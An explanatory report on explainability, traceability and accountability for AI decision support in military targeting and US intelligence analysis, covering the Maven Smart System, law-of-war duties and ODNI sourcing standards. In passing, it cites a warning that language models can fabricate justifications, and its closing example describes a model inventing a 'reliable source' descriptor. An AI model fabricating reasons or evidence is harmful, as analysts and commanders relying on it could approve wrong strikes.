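# Explainability and accountability requirements for AI in military and intelligence decisions

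## How AI enters military and intelligence decisions, and who needs reasons

Armed forces and intelligence agencies use artificial intelligence to recognise objects in images, transcribe speech, combine reports from many sources, rank possible targets and draft assessments. The people who act on these outputs usually have to give someone reasons for their decisions. A commander must be able to say why a building was a lawful target, and an analyst must say how certain an assessment is and what evidence supports it. After a mistake, an inspector or a court may question both. Explainability requirements concern the reasons, while accountability requirements concern who must give them and what happens if they are inadequate. Both duties are older than AI, but they are harder to meet when part of the work behind a decision is done by software whose makers often cannot say why it produced a given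 result.

Most of this software is decision support, meaning that it analyses data or recommends actions to a person, who then decides. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. Diplomats have debated autonomous weapons for years, and Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) argue in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* that this debate has drawn attention away from uses of AI that may matter more. They are also wary of the word "support", because software can weaken the judgement of the person it is meant to help.

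Decision support systems can also automate steps that follow a decision. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) lists six functions that define such a system: it takes in data of all kinds, generates information tailored to each user, lets users build their own displays, automates steps that carry out a decision, shares its data with other users, and connects directly to existing military systems. For example, the software can automate the steps leading up to a person's approval of an artillery target, then send the fire order to the guns once the person clicks to approve it.

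### The targeting cycle and the intelligence cycle

Targeting means choosing what to attack and matching it with a weapon. Armed forces name and count the steps differently, but the order is roughly find, identify, verify, approve, strike, assess. A sensor picks up something of possible interest, and an image model may draw a box around it. Identifying it means establishing whether it is, for example, a mobile radar or a bus. To verify, staff check the identification against other sources, ask whether the object is a military objective and still where the image showed it, and look for civilians nearby. A commander with the necessary authority approves the attack, and a unit carries it out. Staff then assess the damage and return any target that survived to the target list.

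Decision support can enter at any of these steps, but it helps more at some than at others. In the US system for planned air attacks, the cycle takes 72 hours from the first guidance to the day of the strikes. Staff develop and rank targets between 60 and 36 hours beforehand, match them with weapons and aircraft between 48 and 18 hours beforehand, and write the orders in the next six hours. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect the largest gains in keeping the target list, allocating aircraft and drafting orders. Planners have mostly kept the list in spreadsheets and slides, and the copies at different commands become inconsistent, which can lead to a strike on civilians or friendly troops. Safety is therefore a reason to automate here, as well as speed. But a shorter cycle also leaves less time for someone to question a target.

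The intelligence cycle runs from collection through processing and analysis to reporting. Processing turns raw material into something a person can use, such as a transcript of an intercepted call, a translation, or a count of vehicles at a depot. Analysts then judge what it means. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) finds AI at several of these stages. Deep-learning models pick out weapons, soldiers and aircraft in live sensor feeds, and other models work on radio, radar and seismic signals. Vendors also advertise language models to produce briefings and draft reports.

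The volume of data makes some use of AI hard to avoid. An executive of the satellite company Maxar estimated in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of its imagery, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from CSIS, a Washington research institute. Software therefore does the first pass, and people look at what it flags. An object the model misses never reaches an analyst, so nobody asks why it wasn't flagged.

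The two cycles meet when an intelligence report enters a target file. A wrong label from the processing stage can then be mistaken for an established fact, unless the file also includes the label's provenance (the recorded origin, date and handling of the information).

### Why the output comes without reasons

Older decision-support software mostly followed rules that people had written. Nadibaidze and colleagues give the example of a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. Anyone who doubts the answer can read the formula and check the inputs. A neural network that identifies tanks has no such formula. It converts an image into numbers and passes them through many layers of multiplication and addition, using millions or billions of values called weights. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights until the network's labels match those on a large set of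 examples. No engineer writes a rule about barrels or tracks, and if the network has learned something like one, it is spread across the weights in a form that people cannot simply read. The network outputs only a label and a score. Researchers have methods for recovering part of the explanation, but these take extra work and introduce their own errors. A language model will write out reasons when a user asks for them, but those reasons are also the output of a neural network. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns commanders that language models can fabricate justifications and make users readier to accept a wrong recommendation.

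### The Maven Smart System

The best-documented case is Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Its original task was to spot possible targets in many hours of drone video. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, a data-analysis company, took its place, and the project led to a software platform called the Maven Smart System.

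Image detection is now only one part of the system. By 2024 the version at Central Command, the headquarters for US operations in the Middle East, combined 179 data sources on one map, including satellite pictures, drone video and other intelligence. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, as CSIS describes them, a model marks a possible target with a yellow box. A user selects the target, and the software proposes aircraft or other means of attack, compared by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user then orders the strike and watches its effects on the same screen. Analysts remain responsible for validating the models' labels, and the platform lets them do this quickly.

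A language model came later. In November 2024 Palantir announced a partnership to bring Claude, made by the AI company Anthropic, to classified networks. Language models let users question the data in ordinary English and search for patterns across thousands of detections. According to a Pentagon spokesperson quoted in Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*, they can also sift libraries of intelligence reports and draft summaries or courses of action. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), commanders could use the combined system to generate target lists by type, rank them by strategic importance, and produce new lists from damage reports within minutes. The last step of the targeting cycle then feeds directly into the first.

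US forces used the system at full scale in the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. It helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. A school in Minab was among the places hit that day. After 38 days, the number of targets struck had passed 13,000. These rates do not measure how long anyone spent on a target, since planners prepare many targets well before a war and many teams work in parallel.

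It is less clear how much of the target list came from software. Kane and Chaudhry, citing the Washington Post, write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (2026) that Central Command used Claude and Maven to "generate and prioritize" roughly 1,000 targets. According to The Decoder's account of the Post's reporting, the system suggested hundreds of targets, with coordinates and priorities, and 1,000 is the number US forces struck. The Decoder's more modest account is safer to rely on. George Washington University's *Anthropic’s Claude AI is Central to U.S. Military* (2026) noted that in early March the evidence for Claude's role came from two unnamed sources and the Pentagon had not clarified how it was using the model. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, has said that humans will always make the final decision on what to shoot.

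Claims about efficiency need similar care. Using Maven, about 20 people in the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps did the targeting work that had taken some 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. But this compares an exercise with a war, and headcounts don't measure how many targets each group got wrong. In an interview reported by Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*, Palantir's technology chief says that planning 1,000 strikes in a day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours. Sankar denies that AI picks the targets. His figure is a vendor's, and if it is right, the planner has an average of 14 seconds per strike. Other people may check the targets before and after, but the planner has no time to weigh reasons for each one.

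Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reported that a senior Pentagon official put the number of Maven users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September. Maven no longer uses Claude. Anthropic had insisted on contract terms against mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon wanted the model for all lawful purposes and eventually designated the company a supply chain risk. By September, Maven's users had moved to models including ChatGPT and Grok, according to an official quoted by Vincent (2026) in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

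### Explanation, justification, traceability, accountability

People often use these words as if they meant the same thing, and a system can supply one while lacking the others. Suppose an image model marks a lorry in a satellite picture as a missile launcher, with a confidence score of 0.91. (The score is a number the model attaches to its own output. It need not equal the chance of being right.)

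An *explanation* is an account of why the system gave that output, which in this case is that the long cylinder on the back of the lorry raised the score. A *justification* is the evidence and reasoning that make the decision to attack right or reasonable, whatever happened inside the model. Here it might be a later picture of a crew raising the tube, an intercepted order to fire, and a check that the road is clear of civilians. *Traceability* is the ability to follow the output back to its data, model version and human actions. This includes finding out which satellite took the picture and when, which version of the model processed it, and which analyst confirmed the label. *Accountability* is the duty of an identified person or body to answer for the decision and bear its consequences. In this example, the commander who approved the strike has that duty.

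Suppose the cylinder is a water tank. The explanation may still be accurate, because the cylinder did raise the score, but the attack is a mistake. A flawless log would record that mistake in detail without making it more reasonable. Now suppose the lorry is a launcher, and good independent evidence supports this. The commander can then justify the attack without knowing how the model works internally. A superior can also hold the commander to account without a log, although doing so fairly will be much harder.

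### Who needs reasons, and when

| Who | When | What they need to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst | While writing the assessment | Which sources support it, how reliable they are, what else would fit the evidence |
| Operator | Minutes or seconds before acting | Whether the detection is real, current and in the right place |
| Commander | At approval | Whether the evidence is enough to act on, and what remains uncertain |
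| Legal adviser | Before approval | Which facts make this a military objective, and what harm to civilians to expect |
| Tester | Before fielding, and again after changes | How often the system fails, in what conditions, and whether users notice |
| Investigator | Weeks to years afterwards | What each person saw and did, and from which data and model version |
| Court | Afterwards | Whether a person acted lawfully on what they knew or should have found out |
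| Legislature | Afterwards, and at intervals | Whether errors are isolated or regular, and whether the programme keeps to the law |

Operators, testers and commanders need different information. An operator with half a minute can use a date stamp, a second image or a warning that two sources conflict, but not a map of the network's internal activity. That map might help a tester find a fault, but testers mostly need results over thousands of cases, broken down by terrain, weather and sensor, and can do without the reasons for any one output. CSET advises commanders to set the time, place and context in which their units may use a system, because AI tends to fail where conditions differ from its training data. To set those limits without guessing, commanders need to know where the system failed in testing, in a form they can use.

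The legal adviser's position may be changing most. The Guardian, as summarised by The Decoder, reported that Palantir's system uses automated reasoning to evaluate the legal grounds for a strike. If so, the adviser starts from a finished argument instead of a set of facts, and must be able to check the evidence for each step. A fluent summary is of little use for that, and may even hide the gap that the adviser is there to find.

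Investigators have more time than anyone had before the strike, but they can use only the records that someone chose to keep. Those records matter in Maven because its models have changed. Every model fails in its own characteristic ways, as Scientific American wrote when Claude's removal was still pending, and Sankar says that people who build applications on the platform now choose among models from several companies. An investigator examining a strike from March 2026 therefore has to establish which model and version was in use and what it displayed at the time, because asking its replacement the same question would show only how a different model answers.

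## Why the law of war requires reasons for an attack

The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, sets conditions for attacks. They cover what an armed force may attack, what its staff must check first, how much harm to civilians it may accept, and when it must call off an attack. Most of these conditions appear in Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The law of war contains no rule about AI or explanations, but the people who plan or approve an attack need certain facts to tell whether it meets the conditions.

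By June 2025, 175 states had ratified the protocol, according to Wikipedia's *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed but never ratified it, and Israel, India and Turkey did not sign. The treaty therefore does not bind the United States, Israel or Iran, the main parties to the 2026 war. They are still bound by customary law, the rules that states follow in practice and regard as legally binding, whatever treaties they have joined. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* (2026), a legal analysis of the strike on the school in Minab, treats both the protocol's definition of a military objective and its duty to verify targets as custom. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, considers the duty to verify "likely" to be custom, in civil wars as well as wars between states. There has been more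 disagreement about cases of doubt.

### What makes a target lawful

Under the principle of distinction, armed forces may direct attacks only at military objectives. An object qualifies only if it meets both parts of the protocol's test, as Schmitt (2026) stresses in *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target*. It must contribute effectively to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying, capturing or neutralising it must offer a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time".

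An image model's label covers only a small part of this. "Missile launcher, 0.91" describes the nature of one object at the moment a sensor recorded it. That may meet most of the first part for a launcher, which has no civilian use. But the status of a warehouse or a bridge depends on what people do with it, and a model trained to recognise warehouses cannot detect what is inside them. The target file needs separate evidence of the use, the date of that evidence, and an account of what the attack would gain.

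People are harder to classify than objects. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities, and no treaty defines what counts as taking a direct part. *Targeting in the Black Box* (Sullivan, 2024) quotes a US naval handbook that tells combatants to make an "honest determination" from all the relevant facts available. A commander who receives only a rating cannot easily make that determination, because the rating doesn't include the relevant facts.

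Israel's Lavender system illustrates the problem, although the facts are disputed. Wolf recounts a 2024 report in +972 Magazine that the software rated most residents of Gaza from 1 to 100 and proposed those above a threshold as members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Operators reportedly checked only that the person was male. Israel contests this account and has argued that its forces verify targets in the wider process as they would without AI.

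Wolf uses the example to separate the decisions that a single rating combines. Someone decides which class of people is a lawful target, how to sort individuals into that class, and which features count as evidence of membership. The software then classifies each person, and somebody has to identify and locate that person before a strike. Mistakes can occur at every stage. If one feature were a frequent change of address, displaced families would have it too, and an operator looking at the finished rating could not tell that this had affected it. The staff who chose the features could have noticed the problem, so Wolf wants precautions at every stage, not only when the operator reviews the rating.

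### Cases of doubt

If there is doubt whether a person is a civilian, the protocol requires attackers to treat that person as one. Attackers must also presume that buildings that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship, are not being used for military action.

In 2015, the Pentagon's Law of War Manual denied that customary law presumes a person or object to be protected from attack. The 2023 revision reversed this. Commanders must now presume protection unless the information available at the time indicates a military objective. They may still attack despite some doubt if they decide in good faith and take feasible steps to verify the target. Cox (2023), in *Practical Concerns Related to the Presumption of Civilian Status*, objected that the revision imposes on the whole department a practice that the Army's manual calls stricter than the law requires.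 The older American test, which Cox cites from a 2022 legal handbook, required a good-faith decision based on the available information for every target. Commanders need information about the target under either test, but the presumption makes the most difference when they have almost none.

In *Handling Uncertainty in the Law of Attack*, Schmitt (2023) argues that the amount of doubt that rules out an attack depends on the circumstances, so phrases that armed forces have used, such as "reasonable certainty" and "near certainty", cannot set a single cut-off. On Schmitt's account, attackers may accept more doubt when the target is more valuable, and less when a mistake would harm more civilians. They should also discount the target's value for the chance that the identification is wrong, that the weapon fails to destroy the target, and that destroying it does not have the hoped-for effect.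 In an invented example where the probabilities of correct identification, destruction and the hoped-for effect are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, only 36% of the value would remain (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36).

Commanders weigh these factors by judgement rather than multiplication, but the arithmetic shows that a confidence score supplies, at best, only one of the inputs, the 0.9. Software that nominates every target above a fixed score also accepts the same level of doubt whether the target is in an empty field or a block of flats.

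The American wording leaves open what "available information" means when a company supplies it. Leins and Durham (2023), in *To Shoot, or Not to Shoot*, discuss commercial satellite data, which someone has to calibrate and validate and an enemy might tamper with. They doubt that anyone can still meaningfully question the automated systems that process such data. If they are right, a commander may have plenty of information in the legal sense but no way to judge it.

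### Checking the target, weighing the harm, calling it off

Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do "everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective. What is feasible depends on time, resources and danger, so a platoon under fire can do less than a headquarters with weeks to prepare. To check a claim, staff have to know where it came from and how old it is. At Minab, planners reportedly relied on a database entry that was years out of date, although public satellite images showed a school. Just Security's analysis finds this reliance difficult to reconcile with the duty to verify, because the building was a fixed site and the planners could have obtained current images. A date beside the entry might have exposed the error, but an explanation of how a neural network works would not have.

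The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and helps to develop the law of war, has applied the duty to decision support. In its observations on *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a report it commissioned from Arthur Holland Michel, it considers one system's output alone unlikely to be enough for a legal assessment. It recommends designs that let users compare an output with another source. That source has to be independent, because two models that draw on the same outdated database can repeat the same error.

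Fast operations could weaken this duty. Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, warn that armed forces may come to regard only the checks that fit the pace as feasible once very fast operations become normal. An attacker could then reduce its legal duty by adopting faster software. This is a prediction about how people will interpret the law, not an interpretation that a court has accepted. There is also a good argument against that interpretation, because the attacker chooses the pace in a planned campaign, so a shortage of time is a much weaker excuse than it would be for troops under fire.

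An attack on a verified military objective may still be unlawful. The rule of proportionality forbids attacks that may be expected to cause civilian harm "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Software can help estimate that harm, but to use the estimate, a commander has to know its assumptions, such as the weapon used, the number of people in the building at the time of the attack, and whether that number includes families who moved in the week before.

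Software is less suited to the other side of the comparison, because the advantage of destroying a target depends on a plan that keeps changing, and there is no common unit for advantage and lives. Sullivan cites Germany's position that "no abstract calculations" are possible, and Canada's that a commander needs an honest and reasonable expectation about what the attack will contribute. The ICRC holds that humans must make the determination. A program that returns only the word "proportionate" has already applied some rate of exchange between deaths and advantage, and a commander who does not know that rate cannot honestly adopt the result as a personal judgement.

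Numbers that look precise also carry a risk. *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting?* traces "quantification logics" in targeting back to the Vietnam War, and argues that commanders must exhaust their duties of care and precaution before and while they weigh harm. However valuable the target, an attack expected to kill ten people is not justified if waiting until evening would reduce that number to two with no loss of military advantage.

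Finally, Article 57 requires an attack to stop if it "becomes apparent" that the target is not a military one, that it has special protection, or that the expected harm would be excessive. Unlike the planning duties, this rule is not limited to those who plan or decide on an attack, so it can apply to a pilot or operator who can still prevent the strike. That person has to know why planners chose the target in order to notice that the reason no longer holds. In the earlier example, a model marked a lorry as a launcher because of the long cylinder on its back. A drone crew who know this have a clear reason to stop if they see people filling buckets from the cylinder, but a crew who know only that the score was 0.91 could take the same people for soldiers.

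### The reasonable commander

Courts judge these decisions by the situation as it appeared to the commander at the time, not by how the attack turned out. Lawyers call this the Rendulic rule, after Lothar Rendulic, a German general whose troops devastated the Norwegian province of Finnmark during their retreat in 1944. He had feared that Soviet forces would pursue him. An American military tribunal at Nuremberg tried him in 1948 and convicted him on other charges, but acquitted him on this one. It doubted that the destruction had been necessary, but found that he could honestly have thought it was, given the situation as it appeared to him.

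The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia set out a more demanding standard in *The Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galic* (2003). Galić had commanded the Bosnian Serb corps that besieged Sarajevo. To decide whether an attack was proportionate, the judges considered what a "reasonably well-informed person" in the attacker's position could have expected, "making reasonable use of the information available". They applied a similar test to the identity of a target, under which nobody may attack a person unless it is reasonable to believe, in the circumstances and on the information at hand, that the person is a combatant. The judges also noted a declaration that Germany made on ratifying the protocol, which rules out judging a commander by hindsight.

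This standard protects people who make reasonable mistakes, but acting honestly is not enough to meet it. In one shelling the tribunal examined, half the victims were soldiers, but the judges still found that the attack as planned was clearly expected to cause excessive civilian harm. The standard also takes into account what the attacker should have found out. Woodcock and Dorsey argue that if intelligence analysts had already warned that a target database was out of date, commanders should have known of the risk, even if the warning never reached them.

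If a commander's only reason for an attack is that the screen showed a score of 0.91, a court deciding whether the attack was reasonable would have to work out what a well-informed person would conclude from that number. That depends on whether 0.91 is close to the real chance of being right, whether that holds for this sensor and terrain, and what harmless objects get the same score. Without any of this information, the court can examine only the commander's decision to trust the software, for which the commander has given no grounds.

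Commanders have always acted on judgements whose inner workings they could not inspect. A forward observer who radios in a sighting cannot describe how their brain recognised the object, but the commander can ask what they saw, from what distance, and whether it might have been a water tanker. The commander also knows from experience what mistakes trained observers tend to make. An AI output could meet the standard in a similar way if it came with the evidence in the particular case and a record of how often such outputs have been right, neither of which necessarily explains what happened inside the model.

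### Legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of the protocol requires a legal check long before any attack. A state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. Lawyers disagree about whether states outside the protocol must also conduct formal reviews. Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, think customary international law arguably requires them to.

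The reviewers must establish, among other things, that users can direct the weapon at a specific military objective. *Algorithmic fog of war* (Kwik and Van Engers, 2021) gives the example of the M-87 Orkan, a rocket system that the Yugoslav tribunal regarded as indiscriminate because its users could not aim it at particular targets in Zagreb. Reviewers can measure how far a rocket's shots scatter, but an opaque model is harder to assess because its accuracy on test data may not carry over to a new battlefield and nobody can list every situation in which it might fail. The law does not require perfection, but states have not agreed on an acceptable error rate.

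A review can still be useful if it sets limits on how a system is used. Reviewers may approve the system only for some conditions and tell users where it becomes unreliable. Kwik and Van Engers cite the American Patriot missile system, which shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, as an example of what can happen when people in the field aren't told about known weaknesses.

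Approving a weapon does not make every later use of it lawful. A precision-guided bomb will pass review easily, but an air force that uses it to destroy a neighbourhood because one flat contains weapons breaks the law. Assaad and Dorsey argue that Lavender and the Gospel, another Israeli target-generation system, could in principle have satisfied Article 36, and that the problem is how staff use such systems. A model could perform well in a review where analysts spend an hour on each output, then be deployed in a headquarters where they spend a minute on each.

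The scope of the duty is also uncertain. Assaad and Dorsey would count software that recommends a target as a means or method of warfare, although it is not obviously a weapon. They add that such software changes after approval, and that a shift like Maven's from video analysis to targeting would call for a new review. The same reasoning seems to apply to replacing Claude in Maven.

### Whether the law requires explainable AI

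No article of the protocol mentions explainability. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) urges states to require explainability and traceability in all military AI systems. The harder legal question is whether the duties governing attacks already imply this requirement.

Sullivan argues that the law of war requires reasons for an attack, because commanders can hardly verify a target if they don't know what information led an AI system to select it or how the system weighed that information. The problem is worse in proportionality assessments, where an opaque system may have made the value judgement itself. The ICRC similarly recommends design and use measures to ensure that users can "understand and challenge" outputs. Its firmer legal claim, however, concerns sole reliance on one output, and a second source of evidence could address that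 concern without any explanation from the model.

Kwik and Van Engers go further and conclude that fully opaque AI, with no degree of interpretability, is inconsistent with states' obligations. Their main ground is foreseeability, since people who must anticipate the effects of an attack need to be able to predict what their weapon will do. They think commanders need a reasonable understanding of how the system will behave in the situation, not the ability to audit an algorithm in the field. Knowing how inputs affect outputs would probably provide that understanding, and such knowledge is closer to a good set of test results than to an explanation of one output. Their article deals mainly with physical weapons and sets aside purely digital systems that support decisions. According to the Asser Institute's *Performance or explainability* (2024), they have since derived a guideline from existing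 law for balancing performance and explainability. If the law allows such a balance, it does not require as much explainability as engineers can build.

Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, argues that users need predictability far more than explanations. For example, the person who launches an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar emissions, must know when it will work and when it will go wrong. Wood compares advanced AI to animals in combat roles, which people can work with safely if they can predict the animals' behaviour, even if they can't fully explain it. Explanations mostly help designers and engineers find faults, and may do harm if they lead users to be less careful.

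This can be turned into a stronger legal argument, because the protocol governs what attackers do and does not prescribe their tools. If an opaque system mistakes fewer civilian buildings for military ones than trained analysts do, then using it may be part of doing everything feasible to verify a target, and refusing to use it could breach that duty. But Wood's own argument assumes that armed forces act in good faith and set their systems cautiously, missing some real targets in order to avoid false ones. It does not cover a headquarters that lowers the threshold for identifying targets because it has run out of them. Wood's simplest examples are also weapons that respond to clear physical signals, and membership of an armed group produces no such signal.

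Distinguishing explanation from justification narrows the disagreement. The law requires a justification for every attack, but it requires an explanation of the model only where the justification would fail without one. If independent evidence supports the attack, as in the lorry example, the model can remain opaque. If the justification depends mainly on the model's output, the commander needs either the basis for that output or strong test results from similar conditions.

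Test records help with some legal duties more than others. Testers can check how well a model identifies launchers by comparing its labels with the correct answers over thousands of images. They have no correct answers for whether twelve expected deaths are excessive, so no accuracy score can show that a system judges proportionality well. For that judgement, the commander has to be able to follow and adopt the reasons. *The Law of Targeting's Mechanization and Objectivization* (2025) argues that AI is pushing open-ended rules like proportionality towards mechanical, objective measures, which would make it tempting to treat proportionality as if it had answers that could be checked. Direct participation in hostilities falls between the two cases, because investigators can sometimes establish later what a person was doing, but rarely for a large and representative sample.

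Even a narrow duty to explain would leave open what counts as an adequate explanation. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) describes this question as deeply contested in both philosophy and law. Some guidance may come from the "Manual on the International Law Applicable to Artificial Intelligence in Warfare", a 2025–2027 project whose drafters include Jonathan Kwik (Völkerrechtsblog, *Jonathan Kwik*). Expert manuals do not bind states, but military lawyers often consult them.

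Until then, those who say verification requires explainable AI have to show that explanations are faithful, meaning that they reflect what produced the output, and that people who receive them catch errors they would otherwise miss. If people would catch the same errors by checking a dated second image, the explanation adds nothing that the law requires. Those who would rely on an opaque system have to produce error rates for the version in use, measured in conditions like those of the attack and against an enemy who is trying to deceive it. They must compare these rates with those of analysts who have the same evidence and a realistic amount of time. An average error rate is not enough, because a system that makes fewer errors overall might still make most of them on schools and clinics.

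## What intelligence analysts must show about sources and certainty

Much of the information in a target file comes from intelligence analysts, who also have to give reasons for what they write. In the United States, written directives prescribe how analysts cite sources, which words they may use for probabilities, and how they separate fact from opinion. Most of these rules are older than language models. Feldman (2026) writes in *The Collection Fallacy* that analysts increasingly use such models in classified settings to process raw material and draft reports.

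### Two failures and a law

Before 11 September 2001, several US agencies held separate pieces of information about the hijackers, but nobody put them together. The agencies made a different kind of mistake in October 2002, when a National Intelligence Estimate, their joint assessment for senior officials, concluded that Iraq was continuing its programmes for weapons of mass destruction. Searches after the 2003 invasion found no such programmes. The claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories rested largely on an informant of German intelligence, code-named Curveball, who later admitted making the story up. The estimate also stated levels of confidence without explaining them, as the National Intelligence University (2024) points out in a paper on the history of such statements.

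Congress responded with the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004. The act required the new Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US spy agencies, to make someone responsible for the quality of finished intelligence. Reports had to be timely, objective, independent of politics and based on all available sources. They also had to "employ the standards of proper analytic tradecraft", as ODNI quotes the act. Reviewers had to check whether reports "properly caveat and express uncertainties or confidence in analytic judgments".

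Intelligence Community Directive 203, which ODNI issued in 2007 and revised in 2015, binds every US intelligence agency. Agency heads must ensure that reports comply, train analysts every year and review a selection of finished work. ODNI also runs its own reviews and reports the findings to Congress, and an ombuds hears analysts' complaints about bias or political pressure. The directive sets no penalty for a badly supported sentence. It also allows for circumstances, so a report written during a crisis need not be as thorough as a national estimate.

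### The nine tradecraft standards

ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), the text of Directive 203, contains nine tradecraft standards. Analysts must:

1. describe the quality and credibility of their sources, data and methods;
2. express and explain the uncertainty in their main judgements;
3. separate the underlying information from assumptions and judgements;
4. assess plausible alternatives;
5. address what matters to the reader, including the implications;
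6. argue clearly and logically, and acknowledge significant contrary information;
7. explain how a judgement differs from earlier reports, or say that it does not;
8. make the most accurate judgements they can, without avoiding hard ones for fear of being wrong;
9. use images, maps or charts where these help.

Most of these standards concern justification rather than explanation. None requires an account of the analyst's actual thought process, and none mentions AI. McMahon (2024), in *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI*, argues that the word "methodologies" in the first standard is broad enough to cover AI tools. But analysts can disclose only the tools they know about, and software may have sorted or translated the material before it reached them.

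### Likelihood and confidence

For probabilities, the directive prescribes two sets of terms and discourages analysts from mixing them.

| First set | Second set | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% |
| unlikely | improbable | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| likely | probable | 55–80% |
| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% |
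| almost certain | nearly certain | 95–99% |

The percentages matter because everyday usage is looser. A commander who reads that civilians are "unlikely" to be in a building may not realise that the word allows a chance of up to 45%. The cut-offs are conventions, and other services set them differently. Britain's assessment staff also use seven bands but leave gaps between them, with "unlikely" meaning 25–35% and "likely" meaning 55–75%. An American analyst can therefore describe a 42% chance as "unlikely" when a British analyst would call it a "realistic possibility".

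Likelihood is how probable an event is, while confidence reflects the basis for the judgement, including the quantity and quality of the sources and how well the analyst understands the topic. An analyst can be highly confident that the odds of a coup are about even, if good sources show that the army is split. Directive 203 forbids combining a confidence level and a likelihood in one sentence, because readers tend to confuse the two.

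In practice the distinction has not worked well. The 2007 directive required confidence levels without defining them, and the current text still gives no criteria for "high", "moderate" or "low". The National Intelligence University found that all agencies looked mainly at the quality of the sources, but some also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the chance of deception. Many reports seemed to default to "moderate". The two measures also depend on much the same evidence. In one of the university's examples, an analyst calls an invasion almost certain but has low confidence in that judgement, which makes little sense because weak evidence cannot support near-certainty. The university's 2019 paper considered scrapping confidence levels altogether.

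An image model's confidence score fits neither scale. A score of 0.91 does not necessarily mean a 91% chance of being right, so an analyst cannot assume it means "very likely", the term for the 80–95% band. Nor is the score a confidence level in the directive's sense, because it does not account for whether the picture is out of date or whether the source has misled the agency before.

### What Directive 206 requires of a source

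Directive 206, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, requires analysts to add an endnote whenever they cite a source directly or a specific part of the analysis depends on one. The note identifies who produced the information and when, and how a reader can find it. It should cite the most original usable source, so an analyst who learned of an intercepted call from another agency's summary should normally cite the report of the call rather than the summary.

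Each citation also needs a source descriptor, a short account of whatever affects the source's quality. This can include the source's access to the information, motives and possible bias, the technical limits of the collection, and the risk of deception. Analysts must take the descriptor for an intelligence source from the original report, and if they change it substantially, they must say so and explain why. The directive also strongly encourages a summary of all the sources, covering which ones matter most and where they conflict.

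One reason to add a descriptor is that the information is much older than the report. The outdated database entry for the school in Minab needed such a warning. Under the directive, databases are among the products that agencies distribute, but the requirements apply only to product types that agencies have put on a central list. If a report is too urgent to include full sourcing, as in some military operations, the agency must reissue it with the sources within 30 days, which helps an investigator but is too late for the person who approved the strike.

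Neither directive explains how to cite an AI model. ICS 206-01, a supplementary standard from December 2024, does, but only for public and commercial information. Federal News Network reports that it covers both classifiers and generative AI. Pangea Research, a website about open-source intelligence, says the standard treats an AI tool like any other source. The citation must give readers enough information to judge the output, such as the model version and prompt for a language model, or the training data, accuracy and score threshold for an image model. The standard would apply to an image bought from a satellite company, but for an image from a government satellite, analysts have only the general rules of Directive 206, even if the same model labelled both.

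### Testing one sentence

Suppose a language model has three items to work from. The first is a three-day-old satellite image in which an image model has labelled four lorries as missile launchers. The second is a machine translation of an intercepted call in which an officer asks for fuel by Thursday, and the third is a two-year-old report that the site is a missile depot. The model drafts this sentence:

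> We assess with high confidence that the brigade will very likely launch missiles from the northern depot within 48 hours.

The sentence is fluent, but it combines a confidence level with a likelihood, which the second standard forbids. This is easy to correct, since the model can be instructed to separate them and ordinary software can check the wording. Justifying "very likely" is harder, because the model can pick an approved term without any basis for a probability of 80–95%. Someone would need to support that figure with either an argument from the evidence or a record of how often the model's past judgements at that level came true. "High confidence" is also a problem, because in the directive it refers to the analyst's confidence, and no analyst has yet considered the question.

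The draft also fails the first standard because it cites nothing. A language model connected to a document store can add citations, and an analyst can open each one to see whether it supports the claim. But if the report of the call has no source descriptor, the model cannot describe the intercept's reliability. If it adds a phrase such as "a reliable source", it has invented evidence. A more capable model would have the same problem, because the information is not in the file.

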